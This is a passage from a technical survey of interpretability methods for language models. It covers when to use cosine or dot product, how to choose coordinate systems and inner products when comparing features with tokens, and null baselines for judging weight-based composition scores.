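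| Item 1 | Item 2 | User 1 | Cosine between the items | Sum of all squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (1.5, 2) | 0.88 | 21 |
| (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | (6, 0.5) | −0.88 | 81 |
| (1.73, 1) | (1.73, −1) | (1.73, 1) | 0.50 | 16 |

Each row stretches or shrinks the items' coordinates and does the opposite to the users'. The dot products between users and items stay the same, but the items can look unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite.

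Whether training settles on one of these rows depends on its objective. Let X be the table of which users consumed which items. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. Training minimizes the squared error plus one of two common penalties, where λ sets the penalty's strength:

1. λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

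The first penalty depends on A and B only through their product. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ, so the objective is the same for all four rows and the cosines are arbitrary. The second penalty adds up the squared lengths in the last column. For these predictions, the fourth row has the smallest possible sum, and the only other solutions are rotations of it, so the cosine must be 0.50.

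If a model trained with the first penalty has as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero, as in the first row. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained 50-dimensional vectors. They found that three reasonable choices of D gave very different patterns of cosines, though they compared the patterns by eye and not with a score. The second penalty gives a unique set of cosines, but they leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

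Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training objective. If training holds every item vector at length one, the model can no longer stretch the coordinates freely, because stretching would change those lengths. Dividing by length after training doesn't help, because by then the stretch has changed the angles. Bouhsine recommends methods such as CLIP, which matches images to captions and normalizes the vectors before computing the loss.

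The proof has a gap, because changes in different coordinates can cancel. For example, the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length one and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length one but have a cosine of 0.50. With many items in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps them all at length one, so the conclusion should hold in most practical cases. Even when unit length makes the cosines unique, it doesn't guarantee that they measure similarity in meaning.

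The closest match to Steck's first objective inside a transformer is an attention head without rotary embeddings, where the cosine between two tokens' key vectors is arbitrary in the same way. Weight decay works much like the second penalty and tends to lead to a single set of cosines.

Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or larger problems, but their proof covers only linear models. Normalization also rules out stretching the residual stream by different amounts in different directions.

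Bouhsine's remedy doesn't apply to most token lists either, because language models don't usually keep their unembedding vectors at unit length during training. Centering the unembedding makes the cosine between a feature and a token well defined, but that cosine isn't the quantity that training adjusted. Cosine is a more natural score in models that normalize queries and keys, where attention scores are close to cosines.

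### Large attention weights on short vectors

Two older disputes show how much the treatment of length can change a conclusion. The first is about attention, and its evidence comes from running models on text.

An attention head's output is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes its attention weight times the vector the OV matrix produces from it. The size of that contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight, but many researchers had looked only at the weights. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.8.

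*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply. It covered all 144 heads of BERT-base, an early transformer that fills in masked words, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a paragraph. But the separator's transformed vectors were short where its weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its actual contribution was small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

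Common words also contributed less because their transformed vectors were shorter. Across words, rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of the transformed vector but only 0.06 with attention weight, so a researcher who looked only at attention weights would have missed this effect almost entirely.

They also tested the two measures on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector, then compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, including length cut the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent when they matched the word going into the model, and from 47.7 to 41.4 percent when they matched the word coming out. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. This is better evidence than the BERT result alone because the human alignments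 provide an outside standard of correctness.

Later work still took vector length into account but found that other choices mattered more. The follow-up paper *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) examined how much of each token's new vector in BERT-base comes from other tokens.

| What the measure includes | Average share from other tokens |
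|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weights and lengths | 85.2% |
| Weights, lengths and the token's own stream vector | 22.3% |
| All of these and LayerNorm | 18.8% |

Including length lowered the share by 12 points, and including the vector already in the stream lowered it by another 63.

Direction matters too. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) multiply the attention weight and relative length by the cosine between the transformed vector and the layer's total output. They tested this score by deleting tokens in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Deleting the highest-ranked tokens did more damage, and deleting the lowest-ranked did less, than when tokens were ranked by attention weight, either alone or combined with length. They left attention sinks out of the main test because deleting them disrupts a model so badly.

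Newer models also have short vectors at attention sinks. In five open models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the first token's value vector was typically 5 to 30 percent as long as others in the same head. But a short vector can still matter. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector toward zero in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. The vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, and Cunningham and Cirone argue that it cancels the drift from many small attention weights.

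*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a case where the short vectors do seem dispensable. In several vision-language models, image sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the attention on the image but contributed only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. Removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. The image sinks' vectors point roughly the same way as the text sink's, so they mostly duplicate something the model already has.

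### Gender bias in word embeddings

The second dispute is about word embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. A common test called WEAT measures whether "nurse" leans female by comparing the word's cosine with female words to its cosine with male words.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argued that dividing by length makes this test unfair. In word2vec, a vector's length depends on the word's frequency. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both "man" and "woman", whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. Its cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the test finds a male lean where the dot products show none. Only dividing by the gender words' lengths can change which way a word leans, because the neutral word's length divides both dot products equally.

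Their alternative, RIPA, takes the dot product of the word's vector with the difference between the two gender vectors, after scaling that difference to length one. In the example this gives zero. They used RIPA to compare words' gender associations in a word2vec model with those predicted from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia, its training text. Training barely changed the average size of the association for 200 neutral words (−0.006), but increased it by 0.197 for 68 stereotyped words such as "nurse" and by 0.291 for 164 words gendered by definition, such as "queen". They concluded that the embedding amplifies some gender associations without making most words more gendered.

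In the paper's most striking example, WEAT found "door" more male than "curtain" when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", and found the opposite when they were "man" and "woman". Both results came from the cosine test, so the reversal is due to the choice of gender words, not to normalization. The Wikipedia experiment didn't run WEAT on the same words, so it can't show how many conclusions depend on dividing by length.

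Ethayarajh and colleagues also expected RIPA to depend less on which gender words a researcher picks. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested this in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, using 320 professions and ten pairs of gender words. They measured how consistently different pairs gave a profession the same male or female lean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. RIPA scored 0.42 and the cosine test 0.45. For example, RIPA classified "surgeon" as male with "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man".

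The two scores often agree. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, found a correlation of 0.92 between them across words. Consistency was low when they added a third score, based on each word's nearest neighbors. The choice of gender words therefore seems to matter more than the choice between these two scores, at least for ordinary vocabulary.

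The complaint about frequency has held up better. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's frequency. They trained embeddings on the shuffled text, and cosine tests still showed common words leaning male, more strongly the more frequent the word. A score computed directly from co-occurrence counts showed no clear trend. This is strong evidence that the cosine test can show bias where none exists, but they didn't test RIPA, so it doesn't show that keeping the lengths would solve the problem.

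### Reading a list that doesn't name its score

A vector's length is a signal when it affects the model's later computation, as it does for unembedding vectors and for the transformed vectors inside an attention head. It is an artifact when it comes from a convention, such as the scale of a transcoder feature, or is left over from initialization. Real differences in length can still make a readout harder to interpret, as when glitch tokens appear in lists meant to label heads.

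Papers don't always specify which score was used for a token list. Any score above 1 or below −1 rules out cosine, but smaller scores are possible whether or not vector length was counted. Glitch tokens near the top of a GPT-2 list suggest that the researcher kept the lengths. A list without glitch tokens is weaker evidence that the researcher removed the lengths, because the tokens may have been filtered out.

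Some conclusions are the same whether or not scores are divided by vector length. Dividing by a positive length can't change a score's sign, so with the same centering, both methods give the same sets of positive and negative tokens. Two tokens with positive scores also keep their order if the ratio between their scores is larger than the ratio between the longest and shortest vectors in the vocabulary. The separate input embeddings of OLMo-1B have lengths from about 0.8 to 1.0, so a token whose positive score is more than about 1.25 times another's ranks above it with either method. If the longest vector were four times as long as the shortest, the order would be guaranteed only when one score was more than four times the other.

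A list of Polish surnames supports the claim that a feature is related to Polish surnames, whether the dot product or cosine similarity produced the list. Only the dot product can support the claim that the feature raises one surname's logit more than any other's. If the model's weights are public, a reader can compute both lists in a few seconds and see which one matches the paper's.

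## In which coordinate system should directions be compared with tokens?

Dot products and cosines compare two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so using them assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in a feature's vector as in a token's vector. This is true for a feature's direct effect on the logits, because components only add to the residual stream, and a vector from layer 3 therefore reaches the final normalization in its original coordinates. It is less obvious when comparing a neuron in layer 8 with an input embedding, because eight layers have changed the stream since the embedding.

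### Vectors that write and vectors that read

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish write vectors, which components add to the stream, from read vectors, which components use to read it. Software stores both in the same format, but a change of coordinates affects them in opposite ways. Doubling the stream's first coordinate changes the write vector (1, 1) to (2, 1), so the read vector (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same results. Their dot product is 2 before and after the change.

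The cosine between two write vectors, however, can change with the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but after the same change of coordinates they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Calling two write vectors similar therefore requires choosing an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles. The dot product is the usual choice, but there are others.

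A token's embedding is a write vector and its unembedding is a read vector, so only two of the four ways to pair a feature with a token avoid the choice of coordinate system.

| | Token's embedding (writes) | Token's unembedding vector (reads) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature's encoder vector (reads) | how much the token activates the feature | a similarity, which needs an inner product |
| Feature's decoder vector (writes) | a similarity, which needs an inner product | how much the feature promotes the token |

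### Input tokens or output tokens?

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took public sparse autoencoders trained on three models and computed both pairings that need no inner product. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few of its top hundred tokens. For each pairing, they set the thresholds for these criteria at the medians of one layer and applied them to every other layer.

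| Model | Decoder with unembedding | Encoder with embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | high in early and late layers, average 24.0% | same shape, average 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | high in early and late layers, average 25.6% | same shape, average 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | near zero in early layers, over 50% in the last, average 20.8% | very high in early layers, negligible after the first third, average 8.9% |

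Gemma-2 uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors have an average cosine of about 0.8, so comparing either vector with that matrix gives nearly the same result. Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and its features' encoder and decoder vectors are less alike. Reading its early features only through the unembedding would show almost no connection to tokens, although many of those features activate on particular input tokens.

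The percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Moving them from the 25th to the 75th percentile cut the decoder figure for Gemma-2-9B from 50.5 to 10.0 percent. The pattern across layers changed less, with a rank correlation to the original pattern above 0.95 for the decoder pairings but as low as 0.72 for the encoder pairings. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to whether each model uses a single shared matrix. That is plausible, but they compared only two model families, which also differ in their training and autoencoders.

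They checked the labels with another language model, which was given only the top five tokens and matched about nine in ten labels. This check covered only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, so agreement on borderline features is probably lower. As a second check, they removed semantic features from the model being studied while it ran. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a non-semantic control changed the same logit by about 0.02 to 0.13.

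That comparison favors the semantic features because it uses their own top tokens on the text that activates them most, and because the controls match them in decoder length but not in activation. It is good evidence that a decoder list identifies tokens the feature affects, but weaker evidence that semantic features matter more than others. As Liu and Deng acknowledge, it doesn't test the encoder lists, because removing a feature doesn't show what activates it.

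They also multiplied each decoder vector by the next layer's query and key matrices and simulated the attention from every feature to every other. In Gemma-2-9B, 54 percent of features had more than 95 percent of their attention on just ten others in at least one head. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 10 percent did. Part of this gap may arise because each feature in the simulation competes with the whole dictionary, which has 16,384 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. In real text, only a few hundred might be active. The number of such features in Gemma also rose and fell every two layers, in step with the model's alternation between local and full attention, and dictionary size can't explain that pattern.

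For these attention scores, Liu and Deng normalized each decoder vector separately. To test whether this mattered, they recomputed the scores without normalization for 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation between the two versions ranged across layers from 0.90 to 0.99 for queries and from 0.88 to 0.98 for keys, so normalizing each feature separately changes the ranking only slightly. But this check doesn't cover the division the model applies to the whole stream vector, which can change how a feature at one position compares with a feature at another.

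### A token looks different in each layer

The encoder lists for Llama-3.1-8B become nearly useless after the first third of the network. Later features may no longer respond to particular tokens. It is also possible that they still do, but that earlier layers have replaced each token's embedding with something else, which would make the original embedding the wrong vector to compare the features with. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation from the MLP neurons of a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small.

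The method replaces the embedding matrix with a layer-native token table, which has one row per token for each layer:

1. Take 16 passages of text and choose one position, the same in every passage.
2. Put a token at that position in each passage and record the vector that the layer's MLP reads there.
3. Average the 16 vectors to get the token's row in the table.
4. Subtract the average row from each row and the neurons' average input vector from each input vector, then take the dot product of the neuron's vector with each row.

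Oskin measured which tokens activate a neuron most strongly by substituting 512 common tokens into 16 other passages and averaging the neuron's activation for each token. Reading the neuron's input vector through the vocabulary recovered 7 percent of its eight strongest tokens, compared with 1.6 percent expected by chance. Reading the same vector through the layer's table recovered 58.9 percent.

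The comparison favors the table more than it appears to. The dot product of an input vector with an average input equals the average of the dot products, so the table nearly contains the answer already, apart from the effects of the neuron's nonlinear function and the switch to new passages. Building the table also requires running the model on text, so the readout is no longer purely weight-based. The table does more than change coordinates, because it includes whatever the earlier layers have computed about each token. The 7 percent is more useful for someone working from weights alone, since it means that a list of a neuron's input tokens taken from the vocabulary can be almost entirely wrong.

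Even the table works only for the strongest tokens. When Oskin asked for 256 of the 512 tokens, agreement fell below chance. The cause is GELU, whose output falls as its input rises toward −0.75 and rises after that. About 60 percent of the neurons' inputs were in the falling part, where a higher score means a lower activation. The value side of an attention head has no such function, and agreement there rose from 84 percent for 8 tokens to 90 percent for 128, out of 256 candidates.

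Oskin found a similar problem with connections between components in the middle of the network. One analysis scored the earlier component's output through the unembedding and the later component's input through its own layer's table. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.02, which made the components look unrelated. When both sides used the later layer's table, the correlation for the same connections was 0.28, and the connections beat a random control of the same size in 76 percent of cases.

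The first result compares the tokens that one component promotes in the final output with the tokens that activate another. These needn't match even if the components are connected, so a mismatch isn't evidence against a connection. For example, an earlier component might pass on that a word is a verb in a direction to which the unembedding gives little weight. The second result is evidence of a connection, but a correlation of 0.28 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

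Another test ranked tokens by how strongly they drive a neuron, adding up the contributions of every earlier component. A true driver outranked another token 58 percent of the time if its embedding had little in common with those of the other drivers, and 63 percent of the time if it had more in common. Chance is 50 percent, and shuffling the connections reduced the result to about that level. But a ranking based on which components read similar inputs, whether or not they were connected, did about as well. To separate the two explanations, Oskin deleted 24 random earlier components at a time. The similarity-based scores predicted almost nothing about which tokens would then drive the neuron less, and the connection-based scores did slightly better.

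A virtual weight measures the direct connection correctly without any rotation between layers' coordinates, but labeling either end with a token requires the token's representation in that layer. Yao and colleagues warn against treating a direction as the same in two layers just because they have the same width. For a token or concept, Oskin's measurements support them, since the best rotation from one layer's token table to the next turned it by a median of 56 degrees. A vector already in the stream, however, stays where it was, and later layers add their responses to it. When Oskin added a vector just before the fourth layer, the change it caused three layers later had a cosine of 0.70 with the original vector and 0.60 with a version rotated to follow the stream's average movement.

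### An inner product from the unembedding

Comparing two features' outputs, or two tokens, requires an inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training doesn't determine one. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and the final residual stream vectors by the inverse of its transpose leaves every output probability the same but can change the angles between token vectors.

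As with Cain's similar argument, normalization rules out most of these changes in a whole transformer, so ordinary cosines in the residual stream are well defined after folding. They still might not correspond to any difference in meaning, which is the problem Park and colleagues want to solve.

They represent a concept such as male→female by the average difference between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Their causal inner product makes separable concepts perpendicular. To find it, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, its score on one concept is uncorrelated with its score on a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads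 to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between unembedding vectors and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The assumptions leave one free positive number for each dimension of the stream. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing.

An equivalent procedure is to whiten the unembedding vectors, rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction, and then take the ordinary dot product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes both versions and treats products near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable.

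For write vectors, the matching formula uses the covariance instead of its inverse and compares two features' effects on the centered logits. In the earlier three-token example, the features that wrote (1, 0) and (0, 1) had a cosine of 0 in the stream and 0.94 in their effects on the centered logits. The causal inner product also gives 0.94. It is therefore a sensible way to check whether two features have similar direct effects, although it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however rare.

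In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary inner product also worked surprisingly well, with some exceptions. For example, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many unrelated concepts, and the causal inner product greatly reduced this overlap. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to separate the concepts, while the causal one still separated them. Park and colleagues suggest that the zero point of the vectors may matter in Gemma because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. But their concept vectors are differences between tokens, so any shift common to all tokens cancels out. A more likely explanation is that some directions are much stronger than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows that gradient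 descent can favor solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, even though the training objective doesn't require it, which may help explain why ordinary angles often work.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. They reused the code from a follow-up by Park and colleagues on hierarchies of concepts, such as mammals within animals. Words for joy were perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories that mixed toasters, penguins and jelly gave the same pattern, and so did a random, untrained unembedding.

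The three-token example shows why. Whitening turns its tokens into the corners of an equilateral triangle, and would do the same to any three tokens in two dimensions that don't lie on one line, so it erases whatever training did to the angles between them. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't erase all the learned structure. But random vectors in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude, so we would expect a value near zero without any learned structure.

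This criticism is right about the perpendicular pairs. The exceptions are more informative, such as the groups of related verb and language concepts that still overlapped in LLaMA-2. But some of these overlaps would appear even if the word vectors were random. For example, the difference vectors for "accept, accepts" and "accept, accepted" are both computed by subtracting the vector for "accept", and this shared term alone gives them a cosine of about 0.5.

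Park and colleagues also used the causal inner product to steer the model. They multiplied the male→female direction by the inverse covariance and added the result to the final vector for "Long live the". "Queen" became more likely than "king", while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. The change in those odds equals the causal inner product between the gender direction and the capitalization pair, multiplied by the size of the addition. A near-zero product therefore guarantees that the odds hardly change, so this result is not independent support. Park and colleagues also limit their claims to the model's final vectors and leave its weights and middle layers to future work, so using the causal inner product for a feature in layer 10 goes beyond their evidence.

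### A few very large coordinates

A cosine can also depend mostly on one or two coordinates. The vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998, but without the first coordinate it would be 0. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few dominant coordinates, like the outliers described earlier, can largely determine a cosine.

If the large coordinate is nearly the same in every vector, subtracting the average vector removes the problem. Oskin's comparison of written and rotated vectors used differences between two runs of the model, which has the same effect. Oskin also removed the ten coordinates that carried most of the change, and no result moved by more than 0.012. If the large coordinate varies a lot from one vector to another, subtracting the average isn't enough. Per-coordinate standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate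 has a similar influence on the cosine.

Standardizing only one side of the dot product between a feature and the unembedding vectors makes the token scores wrong. Suppose the stream's two coordinates have SDs of 10 and 1, and a feature writes (10, 1). Token A's unembedding vector is (0.5, 0) and token B's is (0, 4), so their scores are 5 and 4. Dividing the feature's coordinates by the SDs gives (1, 1), and the scores become 0.5 and 4, which wrongly puts B first. The unembedding vectors are read vectors, so standardizing them means multiplying their coordinates by the SDs, which restores the scores of 5 and 4. Standardization is useful for comparing two write vectors, but it doesn't improve a feature's token list.

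| Method | What it makes equal | Does rotating the stream change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | nothing | no |
| Standardizing, then cosine | the spread of each coordinate | yes |
| Whitening, then cosine | the spread in every direction | no |

Whitening avoids the dependence on coordinates, but it amplifies weak directions. In GPT-2 small, movement along some directions has almost no effect on the logits. If the tokens' spread along one of these directions is a hundredth of the typical spread, whitening enlarges it a hundredfold relative to the others. The similarity between two tokens could then depend mostly on differences that hardly affect the logits.

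### Neurons or singular vectors?

The choice of basis also matters when summarizing a whole weight matrix. An MLP's output matrix has one column per neuron, so the obvious approach is to make a token list for each column. Another is to make one for each direction in the matrix's singular value decomposition, starting with the direction the matrix writes most strongly overall.

Suppose two gated neurons write (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their strongest singular direction is (1, 0), because both neurons write 2 along it and their second coordinates have opposite signs.

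| Token | Unembedding vector | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Top singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Q | (0.8, 0.9) | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| R | (0.8, −0.9) | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Token P ranks first for the singular direction but not for either neuron. Singular vectors highlight what many neurons share, which is easy to miss when reading neurons one at a time, whereas individual neurons highlight the combinations that the model can activate separately.

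Writing along a strong singular direction may also require a pattern of activations that rarely or never occurs. The second singular direction here is (0, 1), and writing only along it requires the two neurons to have equal and opposite activations. Gated neurons can do that, but an ordinary GELU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so two GELU neurons can do it only with small activations.

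The singular list also depends on the arbitrary scale of gated neurons. If neuron 1's output vector triples and its up vector shrinks to a third, each neuron's list keeps its order, but the top singular direction moves to about (0.92, 0.40). Q now ranks first, with a score of 1.09 against 0.92 for P. Before applying the decomposition to a gated MLP, a researcher has to fix the neurons' scales, for example based on how strongly each neuron activates on text.

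For an attention head, the singular vectors of the OV product are a better choice than the columns of the output matrix, because the columns depend on an arbitrary basis. The singular vectors of a query or key matrix alone have the same problem. Yao and colleagues point out that comparisons of singular vectors inside a head's own space depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates, whereas the part of the residual stream that the head reads does not.

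Even for an OV product, calling one direction the strongest requires an inner product. The usual singular value decomposition measures strength by length in the residual stream. Multiplying the OV product by the folded and centered unembedding before decomposing it ranks directions by their direct effect on the logits instead, which can change both the directions and their order. Singular vectors also have no fixed sign, because flipping both the input and output directions leaves the matrix unchanged. The two ends of a singular vector's token list are therefore interchangeable until the researcher checks which sign the head's input usually has along the input direction.

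## How large must a score be before it means something?

A single score is hard to judge even after a researcher has settled the scale, the centering and the coordinate system. Suppose two heads have a composition score of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all scores are tiny in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the heads are unconnected. To judge it, the researcher needs a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the two heads had no real connection.

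### Chance depends on the width of the stream

For a component that writes with a matrix W and a later component that reads with a matrix R, the composition score is:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

Wang's proof that the squared score averages 1/d by chance, where d is the width of the stream, comes down to three steps.

1. Take a vector of length one that points in a random direction. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Its squared cosine with any fixed direction therefore averages 1/d too.
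2. Split R into the perpendicular directions it reads and W into the perpendicular directions it writes, using the singular value decomposition. Let p be the share of R's total squared singular values that belongs to one read direction, and q the same share for one write direction. C² is then the sum of p · q · cos² over all pairs of a read direction and a write direction.
3. The shares on each side add up to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. Each squared cosine averages 1/d under a random rotation, so C² does as well, whatever the singular values are.

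The square root of 1/d is therefore a natural yardstick for the score itself.

| Width of the stream | Chance scale | A score of 0.05 is | Random pairs of vectors that score at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.036 | 1.4 times the chance scale | 17% |
| 4,096 (Pythia-6.9B) | 0.016 | 3.2 times the chance scale | 0.14% |

A score of 0.05 is unremarkable for two vectors in GPT-2 small but rare for two vectors in Pythia-6.9B. Comparing raw scores between the models would therefore tend to show stronger connections in GPT-2 small, which is narrower, even if neither model had been trained.

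The last column applies only to pairs of single vectors, such as one neuron's output vector and another neuron's input vector. Their composition score is the absolute value of their cosine. The score for two heads averages over many pairs of directions, so it varies much less by chance. Suppose each of two heads in GPT-2 small uses 64 directions equally strongly. Wang's variance formula then gives the squared score an SD of 2 percent of its mean. A score of 0.05 would be 45 SDs above chance for these heads, but only 0.65 for two single vectors.

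Real heads use some directions more than others, which makes their chance scores vary more. For one trained pair, head 7 of layer 4 (L4H7) and head 10 of layer 8 (L8H10), the squared score is 15.7 standard deviations above chance, although the score itself is only about 1.2 times the chance scale. Therefore, no single cutoff on the raw score can suit both neurons and heads.

Measuring scores in standard deviations (SDs) doesn't make pairs of neurons fully comparable with pairs of attention heads either. A squared score can't be negative, and for two single vectors zero is only 0.7 SDs below the mean, so a pair of neurons can never score significantly below chance. For the heads L4H7 and L8H10, zero is 36 SDs below the mean, which leaves room for a score significantly below chance.

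The number of pairs a researcher searches also matters. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron.

| Size of the cosine | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or more | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 or more | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 or more | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.50 or more | practically none | 2,066 |

A cosine of 0.15 would be convincing for a pair chosen in advance, because only 3 in 100,000 random pairs reach it. But a search through every pair would still find about 18,000 such cosines by chance, or 3.5 percent of those Wang found. Pairs with cosines of 0.50 or more also had correlated activations when the model ran on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

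### Nearly half of all head pairs beat a random rotation

After folding and centering the weights, Wang scored every possible connection in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Wang computed the products efficiently enough to build a complete map of Pythia-6.9B in 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The baseline for head pairs is a rotation null, the distribution of scores expected from randomly rotating one head's directions while keeping both heads' singular values fixed. In GPT-2 small, most pairs scored at least 2 standard deviations from the null's mean.

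| What the earlier head's output enters | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Later head's keys | 55% | 34% |
| Later head's queries | 61% | 27% |
| Later head's values | 25% | 65% |
| Average | 47% | 42% |

In an untrained model of the same shape, only about 2 percent of pairs were that far from chance in either direction, so the departures come from training. After 1,000 training steps, 61 percent of the key connections in Pythia-160m were above chance and none were below. Pairs that overlap less than chance appeared later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

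These results rule out random orientation for most head pairs, but that is a weak conclusion. If trained heads use some directions of the stream more than others, any two heads that mostly use the same ones will score above chance. Suppose every head in GPT-2 small used only the same 384 of the 768 dimensions and had a random orientation within them. The average squared score would be 1/384, twice the chance level. With the equal-strength heads described above, a typical pair would be about 49 SDs above chance, so almost every pair would pass the test even though no pair had a special connection.

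### Comparing a pair with similar pairs

Wang therefore selects connections with a second baseline, fitted to the observed scores.

1. Group the connections by type and by how many layers apart the two components are. For head pairs in GPT-2 small this gives 33 groups.
2. Find each group's median score and its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it equal to the SD if the scores follow a normal distribution.
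3. Count how many of these units each score lies above its group's median, and convert the result to a probability using the normal distribution.
4. Within each type of connection, choose the cutoff with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false selections at or below 5 percent.

This selects 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate connections between heads, or 3.7 percent. With means and ordinary standard deviations instead of medians, the strongest connections inflated the estimate of normal variation by up to five times, and 61 percent of the selected connections were no longer selected.

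47 percent and 3.7 percent can both be right because they come from different comparisons. The rotation null tests whether two heads are more aligned than randomly oriented heads, and the fitted null tests whether they are more aligned than a typical trained pair of the same type at the same distance. A pair can easily pass the first test and fail the second, as every pair might in the example with 384 shared dimensions. Studying how training organizes the stream requires the rotation null, while finding a few connections to investigate requires the fitted one.

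The fitted null assumes that real connections are rare. If most pairs in a group have one, the median pair does too, and the method treats it as ordinary. Nearly every head reads from the embedding, so Wang avoids this null there. The 5 percent error rate also depends on ordinary scores following a normal distribution far from the median, which can't be confirmed from scores near the median. The 1,051 connections are best understood as a list of unusual pairs rather than an estimate of how many heads communicate.

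Components in nearby layers tend to have more in common, so a single baseline pooled across all distances would mostly reflect whichever distances have the most pairs. Grouping pairs by distance avoids this, but scores measured against different groups can't be compared with each other. Statisticians found the same problem with group-specific standards.

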